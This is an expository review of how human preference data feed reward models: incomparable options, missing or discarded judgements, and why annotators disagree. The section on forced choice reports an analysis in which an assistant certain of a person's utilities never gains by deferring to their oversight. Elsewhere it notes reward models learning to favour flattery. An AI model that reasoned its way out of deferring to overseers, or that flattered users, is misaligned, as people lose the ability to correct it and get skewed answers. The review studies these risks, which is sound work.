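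1. At both far ends "incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability stays above a quarter and its loss levels off at a finite value. A convex curve that levels off at both ends of an infinite line must be flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability everywhere on the line.
2. In the middle "equal" is likelier than "incomparable", which must therefore have a probability below a half. At the ends "equal" is less likely than "incomparable". Convexity doesn't allow "equal" to fall and then settle at a positive probability, so it has to fall to zero.
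3. "Better" and "worse" must then share what is left at the ends. Neither may overtake "incomparable", so both keep a positive probability there, and their curves must be flat too.
4. If three of the four probabilities are constant, the fourth is constant as well, which contradicts the fall in "equal".

An "incomparable" label indicates that the utilities differ in opposite directions, but not which option is ahead on which criterion. This makes the training loss non-convex, so training can settle on a poor combination of guesses about which option is ahead. Drago and colleagues' bound on the error of such a solution includes a term that is proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. They give a procedure that finds the best solution for two criteria and utilities that are linear in known features, but leave the problem open for three criteria.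 Non-convexity matters less for language models than for these linear models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights even under Bradley-Terry.

### What the answers can identify

Even unlimited data would leave some of the utilities undetermined. The odds of "better" against "worse" are exp(S), so the answers determine the sum of the criteria just as ordinary comparisons determine a single score. But the frequency of "incomparable" depends on γ and D only through their product, so doubling every difference's distance from the mean and halving γ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

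This ambiguity can affect the ranking. Plan B's differences from plan C were (0, 4) with γ = 1, so plan B beats plan C. Differences of (−2, 6) with γ = 0.5 give exactly the same four probabilities but make the plans incomparable. A developer therefore has to assume a value for γ before the data can show which description is right. Requiring γ to be below 0.71 narrows the range of possible values but does not determine which one to use.

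With two criteria, the only other ambiguity is which learned utility represents which criterion, and a developer can usually resolve that by inspection. With three or more, infinitely many blends of the criteria fit the answers equally well. A learned "strength" utility could contain some convenience and some cost, and more comparisons of this kind would never separate them. Asking annotators about each criterion separately would, but it would take more work per pair.

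Drago and colleagues also assume that the developer knows the number of criteria and tells annotators what they are. That is reasonable for a car that must balance speed against safety, but harder to accept for open-ended conversation, where accuracy, tone, length, caution and originality can all conflict. A developer could estimate the number by checking which value best predicts new answers, but finding the smallest number of utilities that reproduces a given partial order is NP-hard in general.

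The paper's only experiment used no human data. In a simulated grid of 25 cells, a program compared pairs of routes and gave 5,000 answers per run, sampled from the four-answer formula itself. The learner also received the correct value of γ. With two criteria, reaching a target cell and staying near the top row, it recovered both utilities well. When a third criterion, avoiding obstacles, was added, the learner attributed part of the obstacle penalty to the other two, as the theory predicts. The experiment therefore illustrates the mathematics but does not test whether people's answers follow the formula. People may also answer "incomparable" because the request is ambiguous or they lack information, and the model does not account for those reasons.

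### Choosing from the Pareto front

A policy is a rule for what to do or, for a chatbot, a way of responding. When there are several utilities, more than one policy is usually defensible. A policy is on the *Pareto front* if no other policy scores higher on one utility without scoring lower on another. One policy on the front might favour gym programmes and another home sessions. To pick one, a developer usually gives each utility a weight and maximises the weighted sum.

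Equal weights are safe under Drago and colleagues' model, because the answers identify the sum of the criteria. With other weights, the result depends on the assumed γ, which may be wrong. Suppose the developer wants the policy that is best for strength alone, and so chooses weights of 1 and 0. If the assumed γ is twice the true one, training produces the policy that is optimal for true weights of 0.75 and 0.25. That policy is still on the front, but the developer can't reach the extremes. If the assumed γ is half the true one, the true weights become 1.5 and −0.5, and training would reward the model for making plans inconvenient. It is therefore safer to set γ too high than too low.

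With three criteria, only weights fairly close to equal are sure to give a policy on the true front, while more extreme weights are guaranteed to be approximately right. With more than three, the guarantee covers only a region near equal weights, and that region shrinks as criteria are added. The developer is then in nearly the same position as with a single score, at least until annotators supply more than these four answers. A developer can also train one model that takes the weights as an input, so that the weights can be chosen when the model is used.

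### Forced choice as a safety problem

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that forcing annotators to choose can make an AI system less likely to accept human oversight. In its example, an assistant has learned a person's utilities from their choices and has a new plan. It can carry out the plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can approve or veto it.

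Suppose the assistant is certain that the new plan is worth 10 to the person and the existing plan is worth 6, and expects the person to choose correctly 80% of the time. Deferring to the person is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 on average, which is less than the 10 from going ahead with the new plan. An assistant that is certain of someone's utilities and considers that person error-prone never gains by deferring. If the person made no mistakes, deferring would be worth as much as going ahead.

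Forced choice can make a consistent person look error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues assume that someone forced to choose between incomparable options weights the two criteria by w and 1 − w, and that w varies slightly between occasions. Plan A beats plan C whatever w is. Against plan B, its weighted advantage is 2w − 2(1 − w), or 4w − 2, which changes sign at w = 0.5. If w hovers around that value, the person sometimes picks A and sometimes B. An assistant that assumes a single utility will treat these reversals as mistakes, and so has a reason not to ask. If the person can answer "incomparable" and the assistant keeps the utilities separate, no alternative dominates deferring to a rational person. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start".

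Forcing people to choose may make them less consistent. Drago and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people who could put off a decision chose more consistently than people who had to decide.

The safety conclusion also depends on how certain the assistant is. Benavoli and colleagues found that an assistant unsure of the person's utilities may still defer to someone who makes mistakes, and a developer could represent that uncertainty without collecting "incomparable" answers. In 1,000 simulated games with a single utility, an assistant that relied on a point estimate never deferred, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The simulations didn't include forced choices between incomparable options, so only proofs support that part of the case. That part still matters because ordinary reward models combine forced choices with a single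 score and no measure of uncertainty. It is unclear how far the result applies to chatbots, because their training doesn't normally present deferring as a separate action with its own payoff.

A chatbot has to send some response, even when no candidate beats the others. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, however, the assistant takes no action when its options are incomparable, so a user who asked for an exercise plan would not get one. They also describe a two-stage account of human choice that a chatbot could follow. It would discard every option that another one beats, then choose among the rest by a secondary rule. If that rule is a fixed set of positive weights, the chatbot behaves as though it had a single score, but the developer has chosen the weights openly instead of inheriting them from annotators' forced choices. The user could also set the weights, or the chatbot could ask which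 criterion matters more or offer both plans.

If the secondary rule compares each new plan only with the current one, a series of switches can leave the user worse off. Suppose a chatbot starts with plan A, which scores 5 for strength and 3 for convenience. It could switch to plan B (3 and 5), since each is better on one criterion, and then to plan C (4 and 2) for the same reason. But plan C is worse than A on both criteria. Checking each new plan against all the earlier ones prevents this.

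## Missing and discarded judgements

Annotators see far fewer pairs of responses than a developer could ask them about. Ten exercise plans form 45 pairs, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that a typical dataset uses each response in only one comparison, so annotators would compare only five pairs of plans. Other judgements are missing because an annotator skips the question or a developer discards the answer. A missing judgement matters little if its absence is unrelated to what the annotator would have said, but otherwise it can change which response the reward model prefers.

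### How comparisons link responses

Suppose a chatbot writes four responses, W, X, Y and Z. Annotators compare W with X, and 60% prefer W. They also compare Y with Z, and 70% prefer Y. The fitted reward gaps are 0.41 and 0.85, but nobody has compared W or X with Y or Z. Scores of 0.41, 0, 0.85 and 0 for W, X, Y and Z fit the votes perfectly and rank Y first. Subtracting 10 from the scores of Y and Z fits the votes just as well but puts Y far below W and X. More votes on the same two pairs would never show how W and X compare with Y and Z.

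If one more comparison shows that 60% of annotators prefer X to Y, the three reward gaps form a chain, and W must score 1.66 more than Z (0.41 + 0.41 + 0.85, allowing for rounding). The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that 84% of people would choose W over Z, although nobody has compared them. This prediction assumes that reward gaps add up.

Long chains of comparisons give less precise estimates of reward gaps than direct comparisons do. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the responses as points in an electrical circuit and the comparisons as wires, with more votes lowering a wire's resistance. The error in a reward gap depends mainly on the resistance between the two responses, plus a term for how well connected the whole circuit is. With 100 votes on each of the three pairs in the chain, the standard error is about 0.20 for the gap between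 W and X and 0.36 for the gap between W and Z. Another 100 votes comparing W directly with Z would add a second path between them and reduce that gap's standard error to 0.22.

A connected set of comparisons can still fail to produce finite scores. If all 100 annotators choose X over Y, then neither Y nor Z ever beats W or X, and the fit keeps improving as the scores of W and X move further above those of Y and Z. Ford proved in 1957 that a unique, finite solution exists only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other.

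Chatbot rankings easily meet this condition. Sun and colleagues cite a version of Chatbot Arena with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. Reward-model data fall far short of the condition. With one vote per pair, every pair's result is unanimous, and annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links responses to different prompts.

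A reward model avoids this problem by computing each score from the text instead of estimating it separately. If annotators across thousands of prompts tend to prefer plans that need no equipment, the reward model can apply that pattern to a plan that nobody has judged. Statisticians have used the same idea since the 1970s to rate sports teams before they play. How well it works depends on how well the features the model has learned predict what people want.

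Some gaps remain because any feature that two responses share cancels out when annotators compare them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a developer can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the predictions. A score of 3 for an exercise plan and 2 for a piece of tax advice therefore doesn't show that the exercise plan is better. This is mostly harmless in reinforcement learning, which needs to rank responses to the same prompt, but it is a problem for a developer who keeps only responses above a fixed score. Sun and colleagues argue for asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would link the scores across prompts.

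### When people skip the question

Statisticians distinguish missing judgements by whether the reason for their absence is on record. Let R = 1 if an annotator answers, let Y be the annotator's preference, and let X be everything the developer has recorded about the prompt, the responses and the annotator. The judgements are *missing at random* if:

P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X)

Judgements are *missing at random* if, once the developer accounts for the recorded facts, the chance of an answer doesn't depend on what the answer would have been. For example, annotators might skip long responses more often than short ones, regardless of which response they would have preferred. If the chance of an answer still depends on the preference itself, the judgements are *missing not at random*.

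Suppose 100 annotators compare exercise plans A and B, and 50 prefer each. Of those who prefer A, 60% skip the question, perhaps because they feel unqualified to judge barbell training. Only 20% of those who prefer B skip it. The dataset then holds 20 votes for A and 40 for B, so the fitted reward gap between A and B is ln(20/40), or −0.69, when it should be 0. With ten times as many annotators, the votes would be 200 and 400, and the gap would still be −0.69.

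A developer who knew the response rates could correct this by dividing each vote by the probability of receiving it. People who prefer A answer with probability 0.4, so each of their votes counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5. People who prefer B answer with probability 0.8, so each of their votes counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The totals become 20 × 2.5 = 50 for A and 40 × 1.25 = 50 for B, so the fitted gap returns to 0.

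Nobody knows what the 40 people who skipped would have said. If they all preferred A, the true split would be 60–40 and the gap would be 0.41. If they all preferred B, the split would be 20–80 and the gap would be −1.39, so we can't tell from the data which plan is more popular. A developer who doesn't log skips can't even calculate this range, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets often lack detailed records of how tasks reached annotators.

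Recording the reason for skipping can solve the problem. If skipping depended only on whether someone goes to a gym, and the developer had asked about that, the judgements would be missing at random. The developer could then estimate a response rate for gym-goers and for everyone else, and weight the votes accordingly. Weighting still can't correct for a group that never answers, and it is unreliable for people who rarely do. Someone with a 2% chance of answering gets a weight of 50, so a single careless click counts as 50 votes. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) describes the same problem with rare responders in recommender systems, where researchers have used this kind of weighting for years.

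### Evidence from user feedback

Studies of paid annotators who skip pairs are hard to find, so it is unclear how much skipping distorts ordinary preference data. The closest research is on chatbot users, who rate very few of the responses they receive.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a chatbot in everyday use often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did reward the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying good night, so the model learned to score flattery highly. The developers used these predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate responses, not directly as a reward. For the user with the healing knee, the bias against clarifying questions would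 penalise a chatbot for asking about injuries before writing an exercise plan.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for selective feedback by modelling it. They assume that users copy a response only if they both like it and are inclined to act, so the probability of copying is the product of two probabilities. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains a separate network to estimate each. The simpler alternative is to treat every uncopied response as bad.

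The ImplicitRM paper tested its method on three datasets with known ratings, hiding some of the ratings to simulate users who don't respond. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM explained 52% of the variation in the true ratings, against 15% for the simple method. On HelpSteer the figures were 31% and 12%. The best existing methods for learning from incomplete labels reached 48% and 28%, which is most of the improvement over the simple method.

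Real feedback probably wouldn't let the method separate the two probabilities. A copying rate of 20% could mean that half of users like the response and 40% of those copy it, or that 40% like it and half of those copy it. The formula treats the two networks symmetrically, so the feedback alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the model has the right probabilities for each kind of user, but that condition is hard to establish.

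*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows how much prior information about feedback rates improves estimates of the share of a chatbot's responses that users find satisfactory. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated users who give feedback more often when dissatisfied, using GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback as the truth. The plain average of the feedback missed the true share by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical model missed by 4 to 13 points when they gave it prior information about feedback rates. Similar models without that information missed by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of response quality and feedback rates fitted the data equally well.

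Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can infer the necessary information from the feedback itself, using how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. That seems too optimistic, because those counts depend on quality as well as on willingness to respond, just as 20 votes against 40 could reflect either a real preference for B or selective skipping. A random sample of users whom the operator presses for an answer would be a safer source.

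### Throwing away close calls

Developers also leave out data deliberately. When training Llama 3 with DPO, Meta kept pairs where annotators called one response "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses, a rule that Chen and colleagues quote. For Qwen2, Alibaba generated several responses and kept only the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset leaves out items on which annotators disagreed strongly. Vendors deliver human data in weekly batches, and Lambert says developers should expect to discard a larger share of the early ones because of quality problems.

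There are good reasons for this, since ordinary DPO did slightly worse with close calls and people seem to repeat slight preferences less reliably. But a filter based on the annotator's answer makes judgements missing not at random. Suppose 100 annotators compare plans A and B as follows:

| | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
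| All votes | 15 | 45 | 35 | 5 | 0.41 |
| Strong votes only | 15 | – | – | 5 | 1.10 |

Discarding the slight preferences turns a 60–40 split into 75–25 and nearly triples the reward gap. If the strong votes had instead been 5 for A and 15 for B, the filter would have reversed the result. Discarding also wastes paid labels that a tie-aware model could use, and it can leave the reward model overconfident about close calls.

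Most datasets don't record how strongly each annotator felt, so some developers estimate it. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) did this with the ten HH-RLHF reward models mentioned earlier, each trained on the same data in a different order. It defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, averaged across the models. For about a quarter of the pairs this was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher. In one such pair, with a preference strength of −5.86, a user asks how to study efficiently, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

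As a check, GPT-4 judged pairs from a separate validation set. It agreed with 96% of the human labels in the group with the highest preference strength, 54% in the group nearest zero and 16% in the lowest group. New reward models trained on either of the two lowest tenths of the training data, ranked by preference strength, did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on either of the next two were right about half the time. Models trained on higher tenths did better, but training on the top tenth alone did not produce the best model, apparently because the model overfitted to such easy examples.

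These results suggest that preference strength finds mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish them from minority opinions. For example, the ten annotators split 6–4 over the exercise plans. If the reward models have learned the correct gap of 0.41, the six votes for A have a preference strength of 0.41 and the four votes for B have −0.41. Deleting the votes with negative strength would change the split to 6–0, and flipping their labels instead would change it to 10–0.

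Wang and colleagues avoid this by turning the strength into a soft label. A vote for A gets a label of σ(0.41) = 0.6 in favour of A, and a vote for B gets σ(−0.41) = 0.4 in favour of B. All ten votes now imply that A should win 60% of the time, which preserves the split. But the correction is only as accurate as the ten reward models, which learned from the same noisy votes.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to DPO data in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They scored five public datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They then combined the better examples from all five into a new dataset, UltraMix, which was 30% smaller than the best of the originals and gave better results on key benchmarks. They selected examples by prompt quality and task type as well as reward, and found that filtering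 on prompt quality or reward alone was not enough. The improvement therefore doesn't show that dropping close calls helps by itself.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Some recorded judgements should perhaps have been missing. Survey researchers use the term *non-attitude* for an answer given by someone with no opinion, for instance to be cooperative. Under forced choice, such people distort the data much as indifferent annotators do. If 40 annotators prefer plan A, 20 prefer plan B and another 40 have no opinion and pick at random, the vote is 60–40 and the fitted gap is 0.41. If the last group could skip the question, the gap would be 0.69.

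Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where the same person gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly on the grounds that the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. This proportion can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the analysis included only inconsistent answers.

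In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each person's inconsistency by taking how much their ratings varied among prompts on the same theme and dividing it by the variation expected if the prompts had been grouped at random. People with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. Removing the more inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

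The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the majority vote changed on 17 prompts when panels included only consistent annotators and on 11 when they included only inconsistent ones. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6% figure, so that figure should be treated with caution.

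A bigger concern is that the measure doesn't test whether people would repeat their answers. Someone who sees large differences between prompts about weapons, and would rate them the same way next week, can still count as inconsistent. Since the people the filter removes are also more permissive, it may remove a point of view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

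*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested people for *choice blindness*, psychologists' term for failing to notice that someone has changed your answer. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

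Wu's experiment shows that people monitor their choices poorly, but not that 91% of preference labels are meaningless. In 69 of the 200 cases, the participant didn't object but gave a reason that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered it at some level. In 42 cases the reason fitted the swapped response, and in another 71 it was too vague to match to either. The page also gave participants no chance to compare the two responses again. Most importantly, Wu never asked anyone to judge the same pair twice, so the experiment doesn't show that people would choose differently next time.

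Wu also measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model by swapping the winner and loser in some HH-RLHF pairs. Swapping 10% at random lowered a small reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average reward gap was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of labels were wrong, though a larger model's gap didn't halve until 33% were wrong. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern. If 73% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels are wrong, the recorded share preferring A is 64%, so A still wins but the reward gap falls from 1 to 0.57.

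The damage was much greater when the errors fell on close calls. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest reward gaps or on those with the smallest. In the small model, errors on the clearest pairs reversed 23% of its preferences on test data, while errors on the closest pairs reversed 40%. One explanation is that a network can average out scattered mistakes but will learn a consistent mistake about one kind of pair. A developer who keeps close calls therefore has reason to collect several votes on each and store the split as a soft label, since a single vote is least reliable there.

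## Why annotators disagree

When ten annotators split 6–4 over the exercise plans, a soft label of 0.6 records the split but not the reason for it. The developer should side with the majority if the four dissenters misread the plans, but if they want something different from exercise, siding with the majority trains the reward model on a false account of what people like. For years, outside researchers could hardly study why annotators disagree, because public preference datasets either had one annotator per pair or published only a combined label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and looked at what the disputed pairs had in common.

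### Two datasets with several votes per pair

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, rating one response significantly or slightly better than the other, or calling them tied. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two were ordinary crowdworkers.

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset has about 12,000 pairs, including those Nvidia left out of its main release. Annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Three people scored every response, and Nvidia recruited two more when the first three differed by more than two points (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). Zhang and colleagues derived preferences by subtracting one response's score from the other's, treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

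In one study, a pair counted as "diverging" if annotators picked different winners, unless all of them reported a tie or only a slight preference. By that definition, annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The gap doesn't mean much, since most HelpSteer2 pairs had only three annotators and so fewer chances of a dissenting vote.

### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then used the list to label another 50 pairs from each dataset. One pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to about 160%.

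| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt: the responses follow different reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable to help | 4% | 4% |
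| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

(Disputes over safety are probably missing from HelpSteer2 because its guidelines told annotators to flag unsafe content. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's data on harmlessness.)

In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduces the model as a robust and scalable server. The other shows a database command prompt, ready for input. Someone who wants to practise database commands needs the second response, while someone writing a comic sketch might prefer the first. Annotators weren't told the user's purpose, and knowing it might have led them to agree.

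Another user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One response recommends Pollard's rho algorithm, which factorises numbers, and the other recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither finds a generator by itself. An annotator who doesn't know this can only judge the responses by how convincing they sound. Learning more about the user would not help, because the annotator lacks expertise in the subject.

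Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or how the prompt is read, and that most come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. For example, length may not be why annotators split over two answers about gold and silver necklaces, even though one has 356 words and the other 53. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on the exact set of causes (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

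The errors in the table are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss and others forgive. The table has no category for careless clicks or for choices an annotator would make differently on another day. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a purely accidental disagreement would still be attributed to one of those differences.

### Reward models and judges on disputed pairs

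When annotators disagree, for whatever reason, a developer would want the reward model to be less confident about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models behave this way by training Bradley-Terry models, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, either on majority labels or on every vote as a separate example. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it favoured in new pairs.

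| | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators reported a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators disagreed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models' predictions were nearly as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, and on MultiPref the majority-label model's were slightly more confident on disputed pairs. Training on all votes lowered the predicted probabilities on disputed and agreed pairs alike. Excluding ties, the larger side on a disputed MultiPref pair has between 50% and 75% of the votes, so the all-votes model's prediction of 66% is reasonable. Its prediction of 67% on agreed pairs is far too low, because the larger side there has 100% of the votes.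 Soft labels would fix the target for each training pair, but a model must still predict from the text of a new pair whether people will disagree about it, and these models couldn't.

A small reward gap is therefore useless as a warning of disagreement. If it worked, a disputed pair would usually have a smaller gap than an agreed one. Among the models trained on MultiPref, that happened in 44–46% of comparisons between a strongly disputed and an agreed pair, which is worse than tossing a coin. Two larger public reward models did no better, at 49% for Skywork's and 40% for Nvidia's. (Reward models that output a distribution of scores did better.)

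Developers also use language models as judges, asking them which response is better. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner for 73% of the pairs annotators agreed on and 74% of the pairs they disputed, compared with 43% of the pairs most annotators called a tie. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often, for 65% of agreed pairs and 57% of disputed ones.

When annotators disagreed over whether a chatbot should have complied or refused, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For underspecified prompts, it scored responses that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and responses that asked the user for clarification 6.9. The thumbs-up data from chatbot users had a similar bias against clarifying questions. A chatbot designed to ask when a request is unclear could therefore get a lower benchmark score, even if half of users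 would welcome the question.

### More than one acceptable answer

Some disagreement may come from making people choose between answers they would all accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice. They had three language models each answer 107 prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, labour and language. Twenty Malaysians, with three assigned to each prompt, marked every answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason.

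For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers won a majority. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards answers like the second, and that people judged from different cultural and practical points of view.

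The 79% figure can't support that second claim, because participants accepted most of what they saw, marking 625 of 963 answers (65%) as acceptable. If each rating were independent and random, with a 65% chance of being "acceptable", an answer would win at least two votes out of three with probability 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or 0.72. By the same formula, at least two of the three answers would win a majority about 80% of the time. The participants' written reasons suggest that they were not answering at random, but the 79% figure mainly reflects how lenient they were. The study also can't show whether acceptance varied with cultural background, because it had 20 participants, randomly assigned to prompts.

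The study also doesn't show what happens in a trained model, since Chua and colleagues didn't train one. A reward model scores every response, so it can give two acceptable answers almost the same high score. The more useful finding is that in 225 of 321 cases (70%), a participant accepted more than one answer to the same prompt. A forced choice would have recorded a winner in each of those cases, and different participants could have picked different winners without objecting to each other's choice.

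### When experts disagree

If disagreement came mainly from ignorance or carelessness, trained experts with shared instructions should largely agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. They practised together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, then rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential for harm.

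Jafari and colleagues found poor agreement between raters. They measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Ratings diverged most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and least on those about ADHD. The difference between topics was modest, with a typical rating 0.60 points from the group's average for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD.

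Agreement was lowest on whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist, expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that expert A rated 4. Carelessness would not produce such a regular pattern. In interviews, expert C reported giving high marks only when the chatbot stated outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while expert A was satisfied if it didn't pose as a therapist and suggested professional help.

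The experts also had different priorities. Expert A checked first whether anything in a response could hurt the user, expert B whether the response would encourage someone to seek help, and expert C whether it suited the user's culture and circumstances. Choice blindness is a reason for some caution about these explanations, but they match the ratings. Withheld context also caused part of the disagreement. Expert B pointed out that raters have to picture the person receiving the response, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

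These results probably overstate how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed when comparing pairs of responses. If a rater is equally strict with both responses, that strictness doesn't affect which one they prefer. Raters with different priorities can still disagree about a pair. Expert B considered a safe but cold response a failure, while expert A would generally pass it, so the two could easily prefer different responses. With only three raters, the study shows that experts can disagree in this systematic way but not how common it is.

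### Error or legitimate difference?

HelpSteer2 gives some support to the view that disagreement is mostly error. Early in the project, annotators' helpfulness scores had a kappa of 0.47. Wang and colleagues then clarified the guidelines on awkward cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear, and kappa rose to 0.71. But they also removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and kept only the three closest scores out of up to five for each response. If five people give a response 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, this rule keeps 4, 4 and 5, and the data no longer show that two people rated it poorly. Between them, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from people understanding the task better.

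Annotators can also disagree because they misunderstand the task, which is different from making a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the problem. Clearer instructions would fix this better than a separate reward model for each person.

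A more direct test is whether people disagree with each other more than with themselves. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the difference measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) came close to running this test in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with two students per pair. Each student compared the two responses directly and, at another time, scored them one by one. In the direct comparisons, two students gave the same answer (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time. A student's direct comparison matched the preference implied by their own separate scores 60% of the time.

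The students' raw agreement with themselves was barely higher than their agreement with each other, which suggests that lasting differences in taste explain little of the disagreement. Such differences may explain somewhat more after correcting for chance, since kappa was 0.50 within students and 0.40 between them. The change of format probably lowered self-agreement too, because comparing two responses side by side can draw attention to different things than scoring them alone. Even so, the disagreement didn't seem to be tied to particular pairs, since only about a quarter of the items with the strongest disagreement in one format were also among them in the other.

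There is evidence that people often change their choices after three days, and small changes in wording can also affect their judgments. PluriHarms (Ghafouri et al.) compared the harm ratings each person gave to pairs of prompts with the same meaning. In 17% of cases, the person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

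An annotator's answer can change without either answer being wrong. Someone who likes both exercise plans may pick the shorter one on a busy day and the more detailed one at the weekend. Zhang and colleagues found that length, format and interpretation influence people's preferences between ordinary chatbot responses, but the evidence suggests that many of these preferences are too weak to be repeated reliably. The psychiatrists' ratings suggest that firm and lasting differences matter more on questions of professional judgement. A developer who treats all disagreement as noise would therefore lose the most information on subjects such as self-harm, where a wrong answer can do the most damage.

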